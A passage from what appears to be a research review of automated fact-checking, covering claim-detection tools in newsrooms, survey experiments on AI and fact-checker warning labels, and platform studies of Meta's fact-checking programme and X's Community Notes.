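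Full Fact's *Strengthening Arab fact checking* (2026) gives the most detailed evidence on time saved, from a pilot with the Arab Fact-Checking Network. More than 25 organisations used the tools, and 15 answered surveys before and after. Thirteen of the 15 said the tools significantly sped up their work, and 13 said they could monitor more outlets. Seven could check speeches live for the first time.

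These are large changes, and an organisation can hardly be wrong about whether it has started checking speeches live. The time savings are less clear. Before the pilot, one organisation said media monitoring took it less than an hour a day. Afterwards, eight said they could extract claims from interviews and speeches in under an hour, but that may not be the same task. The ten or more organisations that didn't complete both surveys may also have been less impressed.

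During four months of the pilot, members published more than 145 checks with the tools' support. If 25 organisations took part throughout, they averaged about one and a half checks each per month. Members would presumably have published some of those checks without the tools.

| Tool | Users | Items shown to staff | Resulting checks | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech & Check Alerts, 2018 | National fact-checkers in the US | 50 a day | 11 by August | Not measured |
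| Chequeabot, 2019 | Chequeado | – | About one of five a week | "Hours" |
| ClaimHunter and Editor, 2024 | Newtral | – | – | 72% of detection time |
| Full Fact AI, 2024–2025 | More than 40 organisations | Several dozen a day at Full Fact | More than 145 in four months (Arab pilot) | 13 of 15 said work was faster |

All the figures in the table come from the organisations that make or run the tools.

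### Who uses claim detection

People who have tried claim detection tend to like it. *Show Me the Work* (2025) draws on interviews with ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists on five continents, six of whom said they used AI tools to monitor social media or debates for claims. They said the tools saved work and surfaced claims they might have missed. Mistakes didn't bother them much, since a bad suggestion wastes only a moment. A Nigerian journalist had worked out that Full Fact's debate tool favoured sentences with figures or with words such as "highest" and "lowest". A user who knows this can listen for the claims the tool is likely to miss.

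Many newsrooms have never used such a tool. For *Autonomation, not Automation*, Hrckova, Moro and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine fact-checkers from five Slovak, Czech and Polish organisations, and none of them mentioned using ClaimBuster, Full Fact's software or the Latin American equivalents. One checked CrowdTangle, Meta's tool for tracking popular posts, each morning, using lists of up to 800 pages that had spread falsehoods before. Others used a free method, setting up fake Facebook profiles that followed suspicious groups so that the platform would recommend similar content.

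By mid-2024, all 19 organisations in Cuartielles' study of France, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece had used AI in some form, most often for gathering and monitoring material. The tools they listed were mainly reverse image search, video analysis and detectors of synthetic media. Only Newtral, Infoveritas and Science Feedback reported having their own systems for picking false or checkable claims out of a stream of text. So a newsroom that "uses AI for detection" probably doesn't use a check-worthiness ranking.

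### What fact-checkers ask for

Hrckova and colleagues followed their interviews with a survey, answered by 24 people from 21 European organisations. They scored each of 13 problems by multiplying the task's median frequency (1 to 6) by its median difficulty (1 to 5). The highest-scoring problems were in monitoring and in finding evidence, particularly official documents and statistics. This method can understate the importance of tasks that are out of an organisation's reach, which the researchers partly acknowledge. Small organisations gave video and messaging apps lower scores because they lacked the staff to attempt them.

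The fact-checkers enjoyed deciding whether a claim is true and did not find it a burden. This weakens the case for offering article classifiers as help for professionals, because the classifiers automate the step that professionals least want to give up.

For choosing claims, the wishes were fairly specific, and the CheckThat! check-worthiness tasks covered few of them.

Most of the interviewees wanted to hear about a false claim before it went viral. The lab's 2020 Arabic tweets were the most popular on each topic, so a system that ranked them perfectly would mostly have found claims that had already spread. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) finds a "partial disconnection" between what fact-checkers want and what technology offers, and lists detecting fast-spreading claims among the ways software could help.

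The lab's first labels for debates marked every repetition of a claim as check-worthy, so a ranking with the same claim in all of its top five places could get full marks. A fact-checker needs to see the claim only once, preferably with a note of who has already checked it. Eastern European organisations considered searching earlier fact-checks a more urgent problem than Western ones did, partly because false claims often reach them from abroad. Detecting repeats can still be useful. Full Fact's software detected several British MPs repeating a misleading claim about migration, and the charity asked them to correct the record.

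Fact-checkers can't monitor WhatsApp as they do X, so they depend on readers to forward what they receive. Ten survey respondents asked for a tool to collect and prioritise these tips. Debate transcripts don't show what readers are asking about. The Spanish organisation Maldita.es runs its own WhatsApp chatbot, which matches readers' queries to existing checks and groups similar queries. JournalismAI's *Newtral* describes FactFlow AI, a dashboard Newtral developed to monitor Telegram, where many channels are open.

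Fact-checkers spend hours watching video recordings, often without finding anything useful, and most of the Central European interviewees wanted searchable transcripts in their own languages. Another ten survey respondents asked for a tool to follow trending claims or topics on YouTube. The shared tasks usually began with existing transcripts.

The reporters in Raleigh wanted the kind of tweets that Kessler found too local, so no single gold label can suit both newsrooms. *Exploring Multidimensional Checkworthiness* (2024) compares the task to a search engine, whose best results depend on who is searching.

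Research teams know about these needs. Three researchers who worked on the European survey later worked on *MultiCW*, but the models trained on it still rate a text without data on how fast the claim is spreading or how many people have asked about it. Researchers can collect and share text, but platforms and newsrooms hold the other data.

### Choosing claims by likely harm

Some fact-checkers have been trying a selection rule that depends even less on wording. Cunliffe-Jones (2026), in *Fact-checking what matters*, describes a model that organisations in Europe, Africa and the Middle East have tested since 2024. It asks three things in turn:

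- Would somebody who believed the claim have a substantially false understanding of the facts?
- Do enough people believe it to cause a specific harm?
- Do those people have the means and the motive to act on it?

The number of people who must believe a claim before it does harm depends on the harm. A boycott needs thousands of believers to hurt a large company, but one man carried out the armed attack on a Washington pizzeria that a conspiracy theory had linked to child abuse. The false eviction rumour in Aldmere's Mill Road hostel would rank high under this rule if a few families were ready to leave because of it.

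Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison evaluated the 2024 trial and found that the process could help focus limited resources on the most urgent claims. Cunliffe-Jones acknowledges that it is hard to get different people to apply it consistently, and that independent researchers still need to compare its forecasts with what actually happens. Using it to choose claims is also difficult in practice, because the first step is to decide whether the claim is false, using evidence from the fact-check. Somebody therefore has to do part of the check before deciding whether to do it.

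The International Fact-Checking Network reports that Full Fact now uses generative models to estimate potential harm, while people still decide what to investigate. Full Fact does not ask the models whether a claim is true.

### Paying for the tools

Newsrooms have more reason to want these savings than they did in 2018, but less money to pay for them. According to Ryan, ten fact-checking projects started in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. *The Washington Post* dropped the Fact Checker after Kessler took a buyout that July. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers* (2026), about three-quarters of organisations described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis, although 62 per cent reached more people in 2025 than the year before.

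Fact-checkers have also lost tools they used. Meta shut down CrowdTangle in August 2024. The Duke lab retired FactStream, an app that began as a live fact-checking project, at the end of 2024 because it couldn't afford to maintain it. The Arab organisations lost access to Full Fact's software in 2025 when Google cut its funding, and their network's director says they have gone back to slow manual work. Full Fact was still looking for money to restore the service in March 2026.

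Full Fact charges other users for a licence. Four of the ten people interviewed for *Show Me the Work* said cost was an obstacle, and some also preferred free tools because readers can use them to repeat a check. Developing software in-house takes engineers, whom most newsrooms don't have. Newtral has four, but it told Cuartielles that it lacked the time and resources to expand its use of AI. In 2023 a grant of only $7,500 paid for work on adapting Chequeabot for Spanish-language outlets in the United States, according to Factchequeado (2023), which received the grant.

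### What would count as proof

A convincing test would compare newsrooms that have a ranking with similar newsrooms that don't, and measure how many checks they publish, how quickly, and how many people those checks reach. There appears to be no published trial of this kind. *Show Me the Work* describes thorough evaluations of automated fact-checking tools as sparse. *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts* examined research papers that propose such tools and found that only 18 per cent of the clearly described uses came with a citation to show that the idea could work.

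The trial would be fairly easy to design. Each newsroom could have the ranking in randomly chosen weeks. In the other weeks, it should still get the same statements, ordered by time or popularity, so that researchers can isolate the effect of the ranking. Products like Full Fact's also transcribe and search, and a newsroom might benefit from the transcripts while ignoring the ranking. Researchers would count each fact-check in the week the claim appeared, since the check may be published later.

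A trial in one newsroom would be too small. Suppose the newsroom publishes five checks a week and the ranking raises that by a fifth. If it used the ranking for half of a year, it would publish about 156 checks in that half and 130 in the other, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. With four such newsrooms, the totals would be 624 and 520, a gap that chance would produce about one time in 500. News comes in bursts, so the number of checks would vary more than this calculation assumes, and the trial would need more newsrooms. It should also run well beyond the first three months, the period when results for the Duke alerts looked best.

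The number of checks may not be the most important result, either, because a team of four can write only so many articles with any software. The ranking might instead help the team check a claim a few days earlier, or check a serious claim in place of a trivial one. To detect these benefits, the trial would have to record how far each claim had spread when the check came out, and ask editors who don't know which weeks the team had the ranking to judge how much each claim mattered.

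The withdrawal of Full Fact's tools from the Arab network allows an easier test than a trial. About 25 of the network's more than 35 members used the software. Researchers could count each member's fact-checks before and after the cut-off and see whether output fell more among former users than among the other members. The articles are already published and dated, so researchers would only have to count them. The result would be less reliable than a trial's, because the users chose to take part and war has since changed what there is to check in the region.

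## Experiments on warnings issued by algorithms

A platform can show a classifier's results to readers, as a warning under the post, instead of sending them to a newsroom. The warning might reduce readers' belief in the post, their stated willingness to share it, or their actual sharing. One of these can change without the others, and most of the experiments are online surveys, which can measure only belief and intention.

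### The yardstick: labels from fact-checkers

Researchers know much more about warnings from human fact-checkers. In *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (2023), Martel and Rand reviewed the evidence and concluded that labels reduce both belief in false posts and their spread, by amounts that depend on the label and the post. In *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), they pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants, who were randomly assigned to see warnings on most of the false posts or on none.

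The warnings lowered belief in false posts by 27.6 per cent and intention to share them by 24.7 per cent, according to Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024). Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, the reductions were 12.9 and 16.7 per cent. If 30 readers in 100 would otherwise believe a false post, about 22 would still believe it after a warning of average effect.

### What a missing label suggests

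Fact-checkers can label only a fraction of false posts, and readers may take a missing label as a sign that somebody has checked the post and found it true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed that this would be a reasonable inference. Their model uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. In a simplified version without fact-checkers' mistakes, p is the reader's initial belief that a headline is true, and c is the chance that fact-checkers have checked it. A true headline never gets a warning, and a false one escapes with probability 1 − c, so

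p(true | no label) = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

Suppose a reader gives a headline a 0.50 probability of being true and thinks fact-checkers check three-quarters of all headlines. If she sees no warning label, she should raise that probability to 0.80. If she thinks they check one in ten, she should raise it only to 0.53. If fact-checkers also put a "true" label on the headlines they confirm, a headline with no label is one that nobody has checked, and she should stay at 0.50.

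Pennycook and colleagues first tested how warnings affect belief. They recruited 5,271 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, to rate the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false political headlines. One group saw Facebook's "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" warning on six of the false ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187, while unlabelled false headlines rose to 0.229. True headlines rose from 0.530 to 0.542. These changes are small, but the researchers estimate that ratings of unlabelled headlines rose about a third as much as ratings of labelled ones fell. Of the participants they asked, 21.5 per cent thought somebody had checked and verified the unlabelled headlines.

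A second experiment measured intention to share among 1,568 people who said they were willing to share political content. The researchers told participants that fact-checkers had examined three-quarters of the headlines, then put a red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the 16 false ones. Without stamps, participants would consider sharing 29.8 per cent of the false headlines. With them, participants would consider sharing 16.1 per cent of the stamped headlines and 36.2 per cent of the unstamped false ones. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on most of the true headlines. The increase for unstamped headlines disappeared in this group, which was slightly less willing to share them than people who saw no stamps at all.

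Even without the "TRUE" stamps, the warnings lowered intention to share to about 21 per cent for the 16 false headlines taken together. But that depended on stamping most of them, because intention to share fell by 13.7 points for stamped headlines and rose by 6.4 points for unstamped ones. If those effects stayed the same however many headlines were stamped, warnings on fewer than about 32 per cent of false headlines would increase the sharing of false headlines overall.

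This is a good argument for automation, because a classifier can label far more posts than people can. But at its very high threshold, where most of its alerts are right, the invented classifier in the live-feed example catches only 20 per cent of false articles. A platform that chose this threshold to avoid wrong warnings could end up below the break-even point. Bayes' rule suggests that the effect would shrink when labels are so rare, but only if readers realised how rare they were. The platform could instead label every article true or false, but at the original threshold it would then label 200 of the 1,000 false articles as true.

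*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* tested three interventions in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong: fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. It found that they may also make people more suspicious of all information, including true information.

### Labels that credit a machine

Automated labels can fill the gaps only if people pay attention to them. In *Trust It or Not*, Seo, Xiong and Lee (2019) compared three warnings: that a headline was disputed by Snopes and PolitiFact, that it was disputed by a machine-learning algorithm, and the same algorithm warning with a claim of 97 per cent accuracy. The researchers wrote the warnings themselves, without using an algorithm, and put them on every fake headline and no real ones.

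In the main phase, each participant judged eight political headlines, half of them fake. Seo and colleagues measured how well people told the two kinds apart with a statistic called d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of fake headlines that a participant rates inaccurate, F is the share of real headlines she rates inaccurate, and z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A participant who can't tell fake headlines from real ones scores zero, even if she catches every fake by rating every headline inaccurate.

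The first experiment had 552 participants and the second had 624. The second experiment left out the headlines' sources and added a warning with a bar chart of the factors the algorithm had supposedly considered.

| Warning | Fakes rated inaccurate | Real headlines rated accurate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: none | 72.6% | 39.7% | 1.17 |
| Fact-checkers | 79.2% | 45.1% | 1.37 |
| Algorithm | 71.7% | 38.4% | 1.12 |
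| Algorithm, "97% accuracy" | 74.5% | 39.7% | 1.34 |
| Second experiment: none | 70.1% | 44.8% | 1.20 |
| Fact-checkers | 73.9% | 42.5% | 1.33 |
| Algorithm | 73.8% | 39.8% | 1.26 |
| Algorithm with chart | 78.3% | 43.0% | 1.41 |

The plain algorithm warning had no significant effect on detection in either experiment, although it was always correct. Because the chart improved d′, Seo and colleagues conclude that a transparent algorithm is critical to helping people. The evidence for this is thin, since the chart's gain of 0.21 was barely significant (p = 0.048) and about the same size as the fact-checker warning's gain of 0.20 in the first experiment, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.073). None of the warnings significantly changed how many fake headlines people were willing to share.

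The table also contains an indirect test of the implied truth effect. In the first experiment, people who saw fact-checkers' warnings on the fake headlines were more likely to rate the unlabelled real ones accurate. Taking the lack of a warning as a sign of truth helped them, because every fake had a warning. The second experiment did not show the same pattern.

NYU Tandon's *Researchers find that red-flagging misinformation could slow the spread of fake news* describes a study of about 1,500 people in which Yaqub and colleagues (2020) compared warnings from four sources. The warnings said that fact-checking journalists, major news outlets, a majority of Americans or an AI system disputed the story, and their wording was otherwise nearly the same. The AI warning reduced intention to share, but less than the fact-checkers' warning did.

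A later experiment, *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), found no such disadvantage. Warnings from AI, fact-checkers, the platform and other users all lowered trust in false information. The AI warning had the largest effect, but its lead was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All the warnings except the one from other users also slightly reduced intention to share. People may have become more used to taking advice from AI by then, but the studies also used different labels and measures.

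Explaining the system behind a warning seems to make the warning slightly more effective. In *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021) showed 1,473 Americans ten true and ten false headlines and asked how likely they were to share each, on a scale from 1 to 6. The warnings came from an imaginary system that combined AI with ratings from ordinary people. Without warnings, participants rated themselves 0.27 points more likely to share a true headline than a false one. Warnings widened the gap to 0.40, and warnings with an explanation of the system widened it to 0.48. The extra gain from the explanation could be due to chance (p = 0.11), and the explanation did not make people trust the warnings more.

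That explanation was the same on every post. Readers may care more about what is wrong with the particular claim. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* found that people trusted notes explaining why a post was misleading more than flags from experts that gave no explanation.

### When the warning is wrong

Seo and colleagues and Epstein and colleagues tested warnings that were always right, which no classifier can achieve. Lu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators on the Detection and Spread*, used a real classifier to label each of 40 stories on COVID-19 real or fake, and chose its settings so that 30 of the labels were correct. In the first of two experiments, 538 people on Mechanical Turk each judged ten stories and could see how earlier participants had judged them. Some saw the classifier's label before making their own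 initial judgement, some saw it afterwards and some never saw it.

People moved towards the AI's verdict whether or not it was right, so their accuracy rose by 0.15 to 0.17 standard deviations (roughly seven or eight percentage points) when it was right and fell when it was wrong. Even people who had judged a story correctly, and could see that most others agreed with them, became more likely to switch to the AI's wrong answer if they saw it after making their own judgement. When the AI agreed with a correct judgement, people did not stick to that judgement more firmly.

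The second experiment had 1,098 participants and added pictures to the stories. Among people who could see others' judgements and saw the AI's verdict first, correct verdicts raised accuracy by 0.27 standard deviations and wrong ones lowered it by 0.30. An indicator that is right three times in four should therefore help on balance, although Lu and colleagues saw no clear overall effect in the first experiment. *Understanding the Effects of AI-based Credibility Indicators* also found that wrong verdicts can mislead people, and that the AI's verdict influenced them more than an expert's did.

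The balance would be much worse if false articles were rare. In the hypothetical feed where 1 per cent of articles are false, about six in seven warnings would be wrong. If a wrong warning changes readers' beliefs about as much as a correct one, the system will mostly reduce belief in accurate articles. Readers might eventually learn to ignore such warnings, but participants in these experiments had little chance to, because they judged only ten stories each and got no feedback until the end.

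Fact-checks by language models can also be inconclusive. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested how ChatGPT 3.5's fact-checks of 40 political headlines, half of them true, affected 2,159 Americans. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw no fact-checks, some saw ChatGPT's, some could click to see ChatGPT's and some saw fact-checks by people.

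The main outcome was discernment, the share of true headlines that participants believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower with ChatGPT's fact-checks, a difference small enough to be chance, and 18 points higher with human fact-checks. The same measure for sharing was 0.4 points lower with ChatGPT's fact-checks and 9 points higher with human ones. Human fact-checks improved discernment mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, and belief in false ones hardly changed.

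ChatGPT was right about only 21 of the 40 headlines (52 per cent), according to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which counts "unsure" as a wrong answer. The next table shows how belief and intention to share changed with each kind of verdict, compared with people who saw no fact-checks.

| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Belief | Intention to share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | No significant change | +11 points |
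| True | Unsure | 13 | No significant change | No significant change |
| True | False | 4 | −13 points | No significant change |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9 points | +10 points |
| False | False | 18 | No significant change | No significant change |

Every significant change comes from a group of two to four headlines, so the particular headlines chosen could strongly affect the results. Still, the rise for false headlines marked "unsure" makes sense. ChatGPT was unsure about 15 headlines, and 13 of them were true, so a participant who took "unsure" to mean "probably true" would usually have been right. The two false headlines benefited from this inference, as unlabelled posts do.

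### Asking a chatbot

Current models are much better fact-checkers than ChatGPT 3.5, and many people now ask for their verdicts. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok, X's own chatbot, and Perplexity, an AI search tool, between February and September 2025. They also report that seeing such fact-checks shifted people's beliefs towards the truth about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. If so, the poor result for ChatGPT 3.5 probably had more to do with its verdicts than with people's unwillingness to listen to a machine.

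How people respond to a fact-check seems to depend partly on which chatbot they are told produced it. When Renault and colleagues told participants that a fact-check came from Grok, Republicans and Democrats responded differently, but there was no such split for Perplexity. More Republicans than Democrats ask Grok for fact-checks, and the reverse is true of Perplexity.

AI also appeared to help in two other experiments from 2025. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people who received personalised replies from a language model moved further towards the truth than a control group did. LSE USAPP (2025), a blog on American politics from the London School of Economics, describes an experiment in which 1,450 Republicans could interact with invented posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of which were false. The results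 suggest that AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement with such posts. Using a simulated feed is closer to real behaviour than answering a question about sharing, although participants still knew they were in a study.

People who ask a chatbot for a fact-check also differ from people who scroll past a label. When DeVerna and colleagues let participants choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, about half opened nearly all of them and the rest opened few. Participants were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline if they had opened its fact-check, even though ChatGPT had correctly called the headline false. They may have opened fact-checks for headlines they already found plausible, so this doesn't show that the fact-checks increased belief. The group with optional fact-checks was no better or worse at telling true headlines from false ones than people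 who had no fact-checks.

### From a survey to a feed

The effect of warnings on intention to share seems to depend on whether researchers ask about accuracy first. Pennycook and colleagues did so in their first experiment, as did Seo and colleagues and Lu and colleagues, and all found little or no effect on sharing. Epstein and colleagues asked only about sharing, as did Pennycook and colleagues in their second experiment, and both found clear effects. Thinking about accuracy can make people more careful about what they share, so a warning may add little when the control group has also just rated the headline's accuracy.

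The experiments differ in other ways too. In Seo and colleagues' first experiment, for instance, people without warnings were willing to share only 6.5 per cent of fake headlines, which left little room for a reduction. But nobody asks Facebook users to rate a story before they share it, so the experiments in which participants only decided whether to share are probably the better guide.

A more serious obstacle is that people may not notice the warnings. Some of Epstein and colleagues' participants were shown ten warnings and later said they had seen none, while some people in the control group remembered warnings they had never been shown. The researchers recruited 2,512 people, turned away 657 who failed simple quality checks, and lost others before the end of the task, so those who remained were the more attentive ones. People glancing at their phones will miss more warnings than these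 participants did.

The effect of a warning can also fade, while repetition can make a false claim more believable. When Seo and colleagues removed the labels after the first eight headlines, the improvement in detection did not carry over to the next eight, shown minutes later. When some participants returned after a week, they correctly identified 73 per cent of new fake headlines but only 61 per cent of those they had seen before. The gap appeared whether or not they had originally seen warnings. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* notes that the effects of corrections often fade within days or weeks. If a false story about Aldmere's libraries carries a warning on Monday and an unlabelled copy appears the following week, the copy may seem more credible because it is familiar.

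People also have opinions about the companies that issue real labels. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) cites survey experiments in which labels from Facebook and Twitter were less effective on Republicans. It also cites evidence that, among people who distrust news organisations, AI labels reduced trust in false posts more than other labels did. AI labels could therefore persuade some of the people whom fact-checkers persuade least, until those people came to see the AI as partisan too.

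The experiments used an unrealistic mix of headlines, which probably makes warnings look more effective than they are. About half the headlines were false, so participants had good reason to be suspicious and a warning was often useful. In a feed where nearly everything is true, any general rise in suspicion would mostly make people doubt true stories.

Finally, the experiments measure intentions to share rather than actual sharing. Researchers defend the measure by citing evidence that the headlines people say they would share are also the ones that Twitter users share more. That shows that surveys can identify popular headlines, but not that a warning that halves the number of people who say they would share a story would also halve the number who do. Lu and colleagues used participants' stated intentions to simulate how far each story would travel from reader to reader. The AI's verdicts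 made no significant difference to the distance, even when they were right.

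## What platform data show about spread

The last premise in the case for automation is that acting on false claims reduces their spread. Unlike survey experiments on warnings, platform data show what people actually view and share. Researchers have used such data to study two programmes in particular: Meta's partnership with professional fact-checkers, and Community Notes, through which X users add corrections to each other's posts.

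### One verdict, many posts

By the time a fact-checker has finished with a false story, hundreds of people may have posted their own copies of it. Meta's programme, which began on Facebook in late 2016, applies one verdict to many posts:

1. Meta's software flags possibly misleading posts and sends them to outside fact-checkers, according to GZERO Media's *Meta kills fact-checking operation*. The fact-checkers can also choose claims themselves, as a policy brief from De Facto, a French observatory of disinformation, explains.
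2. A fact-checker investigates a claim and publishes an article with a rating.
3. The fact-checker flags posts that carry the claim, and Meta's software looks for others that match.
4. Meta labels those posts and may downrank them, which means showing them to fewer people.

PolitiFact, which was one of the American partners, says people whose posts get a label can appeal or get the rating removed by correcting the post.

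Matching copies is easier for software than judging truth, because the program only has to compare two posts, not check a post against the facts. It still makes mistakes. For example, if a fact-checker rates a picture captioned "Half of Aldmere's libraries closed" as false, the program can easily find exact copies of the picture. But it may miss a post by a resident who restates the claim in her own words, and it may label a post by a neighbour who shares the picture to correct it.

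Meta also penalises accounts. From May 2021, Facebook reduced the distribution of all posts by individuals who repeatedly shared content that fact-checkers had rated, according to Facebook's *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation* (2021). It already penalised pages, groups and websites.

### Reach before and after a rating

Facebook said in 2018 that a fact-checker's flag should cut a story's reach by 80 per cent (White, 2018, *Debunked Fake News Still Being Shared Despite Facebook’s Promises*). A figure like this means little without a comparison group of similar posts that were never rated. Most posts get nearly all their views in the first days, so a post that a fact-checker rates on the third day will lose most of its daily audience whether or not Facebook does anything.

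The figure also excludes posts that the programme missed. Avaaz, a campaign group, found warning labels on only 16 per cent of the health misinformation it examined on Facebook in five countries, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Struggles to Contain Health Misinformation, QAnon*.

Independent researchers have looked at the penalties for repeat offenders. *Measuring the effect of Facebook’s downranking interventions* found that engagement per post fell significantly for groups and websites that kept publishing false stories, after they had published two or more links rated false. Downranking could explain the fall, but fact-checkers tend to pick stories that are spreading fast, so a group may get its second false rating when its engagement is unusually high and about to fall anyway. Emmanuel Vincent, the director of Science Feedback, told a fact-checking conference that the penalties had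 not changed repeat offenders' behaviour in the long run. He also called the 90 days of history that Meta took into account "extremely short", Rappler reports.

Early declines in misinformation can also reverse. Tech Policy Press describes a study of Facebook's policy against vaccine misinformation in which anti-vaccine content declined at first and then recovered. A shorter study would have made the policy look successful, but by the end of this one, anti-vaccine groups had more engagement than expected from their earlier trend.

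The best evidence on Meta's programme comes from *Fact-Checking and Misinformation* (Cage, Gallo and colleagues, 2025). One of the researchers worked as a fact-checker at the French news agency AFP for 18 months from December 2021 and recorded the 944 false stories that came up in editorial meetings. AFP checked some and left others unchecked, for instance because it lacked time or could not find definitive evidence, according to Indicator. The unchecked stories served as the comparison group.

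Fact-checking reduced the circulation of a story on Facebook by about 8 per cent. The whole effect came from stories rated "False", the rating that triggered Meta's most prominent labels and that Meta used as a signal for downranking. Users also deleted posts sharing fact-checked stories more than twice as often, and those who had shared such stories became less likely to share misinformation later.

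The comparison is imperfect because the unchecked group contains more stories that nobody can disprove, and these may circulate for longer than stories a reporter can quickly refute. Still, 8 per cent is a far more believable estimate than 80 of the programme's effect on a story's total circulation, and the two figures may not conflict. If a rating removes 80 per cent of the circulation it can reach, an overall fall of 8 per cent would mean that it reached only a tenth of the total. The rest would have occurred before the check or on copies that nobody matched.

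### Meta's programme by region

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States and rely on a system like X's Community Notes, as Lacourt (2025), in *[US] Meta terminates its fact-checking programme*, records. Mark Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. This is where things stood in late 2026:

| Region | Professional fact-checking | Community Notes |
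|---|---|---|
| United States | Ended in 2025 | Visible to the public |
| Sixteen Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America | Continues during the test | In testing, hidden from the public |
| Europe and other regions | Continues; many contracts run to the end of 2026 | Planned |

Meta wants Community Notes to become its standard way of adding context, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, wants the company to keep both notes and fact-checking. Loupia (2026), in *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine*, reports that a network of 47 Latin American fact-checking organisations has asked Meta not to replace fact-checking with the notes it is testing there. According to Indicator, Meta often pays its remaining fact-checking partners much less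 than before.

Meta reports that in the first year and a half of Community Notes in the United States, 1.4 million contributors produced more than 50,000 published notes, and that more than 200 million people there saw one in July 2026. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, objects that such figures are little evidence of effectiveness. They count notes and readers, and a false post can have many of both without spreading any more slowly.

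Meta also says that it labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did with fact-checks. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had fact-checked since April 2025 and found a note on 3.0 per cent of them. On X the share was 20.5 per cent. Both Meta and Mantzarlis can be right, since contributors may be annotating different posts from those professionals would choose. The effect on false claims then depends on which posts get notes and how far those posts spread, and Meta's figures don't include that.

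Meta ended professional fact-checking in the United States but kept it in other countries, so researchers with access to its data could compare how far the same false stories spread in each country before and after the change.

### Finding a fair comparison on X

X publishes the notes, the ratings and the code behind Community Notes, so researchers know far more about it. Volunteers propose notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate them. X displays a note only if its algorithm finds support for it among raters who have usually disagreed with each other in the past. Most notes don't get that support, so researchers have a comparison group of posts that somebody thought misleading but that never carried a public note.

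Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 posts from March to June 2023. X displayed notes on 6,757 of them. For each of these, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of posts whose notes never appeared:

estimated reposts without the note = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ.

Each y is the repost count of one comparison post, and the weights w are zero or positive. The researchers chose the weights so that the weighted combination closely matched the views, likes, replies and reposts of the post that received a note, using up to 12 hours of data from before the note appeared.

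Suppose a post about Aldmere and its synthetic control each have 1,000 reposts when a note appears on the post. Two days later the control has 1,400 and the noted post has 1,220. The note has prevented 180 reposts, which is 45 per cent of the 400 the post would otherwise have gained in those two days, but only 13 per cent of the 1,400 it would have had in total.

Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, used a different method to study 237,180 posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They paired each noted post with an unnoted post that had a similar author, topic and sentiment, then compared how reposting changed, a design known as difference-in-differences. For example, suppose hourly reposts fell from 100 to 20 on the noted posts and from 100 to 50 on the others. The method assumes that reposts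 of the noted posts would also have fallen to 50 without the notes, so the estimated effect would be 0.20/0.50 − 1, or −60 per cent.

| | Slaughter and colleagues | Chuai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Mix of posts with the same engagement history | One post with similar author and content |
| Reposts after the note | −46.1% | −61.2% |
| All reposts, early ones included | −11.6% | −14.9% |
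| Period for the total | Until two days after the note | First 36 hours of the post |

The repost figures differ mostly because they cover different periods, and the effect was larger in later months. Slaughter and colleagues compare their result with Chuai and colleagues' monthly estimates for the same spring, which ranged from 45.6 to 55.2 per cent. Two quite different ways of choosing comparison posts therefore give similar results.

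Neither study can fully rule out that something else slowed sharing when the note appeared. Raters may approve a note in the same hour that newspapers expose the hoax, and people would then have stopped sharing the post anyway. Slaughter and colleagues tested their method by pretending that each note had appeared an hour early. They correctly found no effect in that hour, but this test doesn't rule out events that coincide with the note. An experiment that X ran when it introduced the feature gives stronger evidence on this point because it had a control group. Users who saw notes liked and reposted misleading posts 25 to 34 per cent less than that group. The experiment could not measure the further reposts that each missing repost might have led to, which may be why the studies of whole posts found larger reductions.

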